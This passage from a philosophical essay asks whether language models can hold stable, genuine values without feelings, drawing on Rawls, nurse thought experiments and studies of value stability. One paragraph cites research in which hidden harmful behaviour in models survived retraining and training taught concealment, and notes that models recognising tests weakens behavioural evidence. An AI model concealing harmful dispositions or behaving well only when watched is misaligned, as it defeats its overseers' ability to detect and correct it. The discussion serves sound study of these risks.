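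Zare uses "integrated self-model" to mean an organisation within the system that keeps track of its abilities, commitments and history, and connects its values to them. It need not be conscious. Some of this does seem necessary. A language model can write as an honest adviser in one conversation and as a swindler in another. An actor who plays Iago keeps his own values, as we can see when he leaves the stage and doesn't try to ruin anyone. If nothing similar stays constant in the model, the good values belong to the adviser's role and not to the model. Nurse B also has to know which errors were hers before she can report them, but she doesn't need to see herself as admirable or disgraced, as pride and shame would require.

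So good values require part of what Zare describes, namely lasting concerns that govern what an agent does in whatever role it takes on. An agent could have these concerns with nothing at stake for itself and without most of the emotions that her conditions make possible.

### How stable a model's values are

Several studies bear on whether language models have lasting concerns. Zare cites Kovač and colleagues (2024), who measured the "rank-order stability" of the values that models expressed in different simulated contexts. Stability is high if those who value honesty more than others do in one context also do so in the next. This stability declined as conversations grew longer. Zare also cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found patterns of activity that correspond to character traits and used them to monitor and change the traits. She concludes that a model's persona is something others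 can adjust, not a commitment that maintains itself.

The first finding is better evidence for this than the second. Surgery changed patient EVR's conduct, and a drug might change anyone's, but we don't conclude that people have no commitments of their own. If a model's values change merely because a conversation goes on, that is more worrying, since long conversations are part of its ordinary use. We would have similar doubts about a nurse whose priorities changed towards the end of every shift.

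Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite work that seems to point the opposite way. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models' preferences already reflect coherent value systems. But values can be coherent without being stable. A man might hold one consistent set of opinions on Monday and a different, equally consistent set on Tuesday. These results also concern the values that models express, which may differ from the values they act on.

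An agent's conduct can change while its values stay the same. In Zare's formula, *a* = π(*x*, *ĉ*), an agent's action *a* depends on its internal state *x* and on its *estimate* of the situation, *ĉ*, which may differ from the real situation, *c*. If nurse B wrongly believes that a patient has to fast, she will refuse him water, although her concern for him has not changed. Zare treats the ability to estimate situations well as part of practical wisdom. When a model gives worse advice late in a conversation, its estimate of the situation may similarly have become less accurate, so researchers would need to check that estimate before concluding that its values have shifted.

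Zare proposes a test of whether a disposition is stable. Researchers would disturb a system's internal state for some time, then stop and observe whether its conduct recovers in situations that do not repeat the original instructions. They would compare it with a second system that had behaved equally well before the disturbance but for a different reason, such as an instruction to behave well. If both recovered in the same way, the test would not have distinguished them.

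Recovery would not show that the disposition was good, either. Zare cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which models' hidden harmful behaviour survived several kinds of further training. One kind could teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of removing it. If a model recognises when someone is testing it, its good conduct is weaker evidence of its dispositions.

### Concern for others without affect

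Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that caring does not require feeling. If it did, even an agent with perfectly stable concerns might not care about anyone. They ask whether an AI system without conscious experience could be a person in the sense used by the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that persons have two "moral powers": a capacity for a sense of justice, and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. They do not think any current system has these powers, but they see no reason in principle why a future one could not. Their imagined system is a more extreme case than Chalmers's Vulcans, who are conscious.

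Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that valuing others "does not reduce to having warm feelings toward them", and that a system that feels nothing could do it. Rawls mentions affections and loyalties in describing a person's conception of the good, which might seem to exclude such a system, but in their view he mentions them because people's aims are not purely selfish. Someone attached to others counts their flourishing among her own ends, gives it weight in her decisions and acts for their sakes. Human beings usually do this with the help of feeling, but a system could do it without feeling if it had a robust disposition to give other people's good the same weight.

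This closely matches nurse B, but how much it supports her depends on the argument's purpose. Rawls wanted an idea of the person that citizens could share despite their philosophical disagreements, so he could not build a disputed theory of the mind into it. That gives a state good reason not to make feeling a condition of personhood, but it doesn't show that feeling plays no part in valuing, so Scheffler could accept the political argument without changing his account. The argument about what attachments do is more relevant here, because it is about something important that nurse B supplies without affection. But it covers only part of what people want from affection, since the dying patient wants someone to be sorry for him, which is different from giving him more weight in a decision.

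Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also consider the objection that nothing can be good for an agent that has no feelings about anything. They answer that, on some theories, something is good for an agent as long as it fits the agent's own aims, and that it would be paternalistic to tell an agent that its considered ends are not good for it. Their answer assumes that the system has ends of its own, which is doubtful for a machine like nurse C. Nurse B can avoid the objection because it concerns what is good for *her*, and she could care about her patients' good even if nothing were good or bad for her.

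Their account of the sense of justice handles nurse C less well. Rawls required people to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take this to mean that people would follow the principles even when they would benefit from breaking them. Nurse A fails this test, but Block's machine, which stores a response for every situation, could pass it without acting from any principle. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that it would also help to look inside a model and find out whether the principles are producing its decisions. Researchers could do this with methods like those Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotions.

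Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave, defines "good values" as "genuine care and ethical motivation combined with the practical wisdom" to apply them in real situations, rather than as a fixed set of correct values. This definition requires a motive and good judgement, and mentions feeling only if "care" implies it. A commentary in Lawfare calls the document Aristotelian to its core, which is fair to its emphasis on judgement over rules. But the definition leaves out a good disposition toward the emotions, which Aristotle thought essential to moral virtue, so it describes nurse B better than it describes his virtuous person.

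The definition describes Anthropic's aim and is not evidence that Claude has good values. In a short summary of the constitution, Anthropic also asks its models to be honest and to act "according to good values". This requires less than genuine care, since even nurse A meets it while the bonus lasts.
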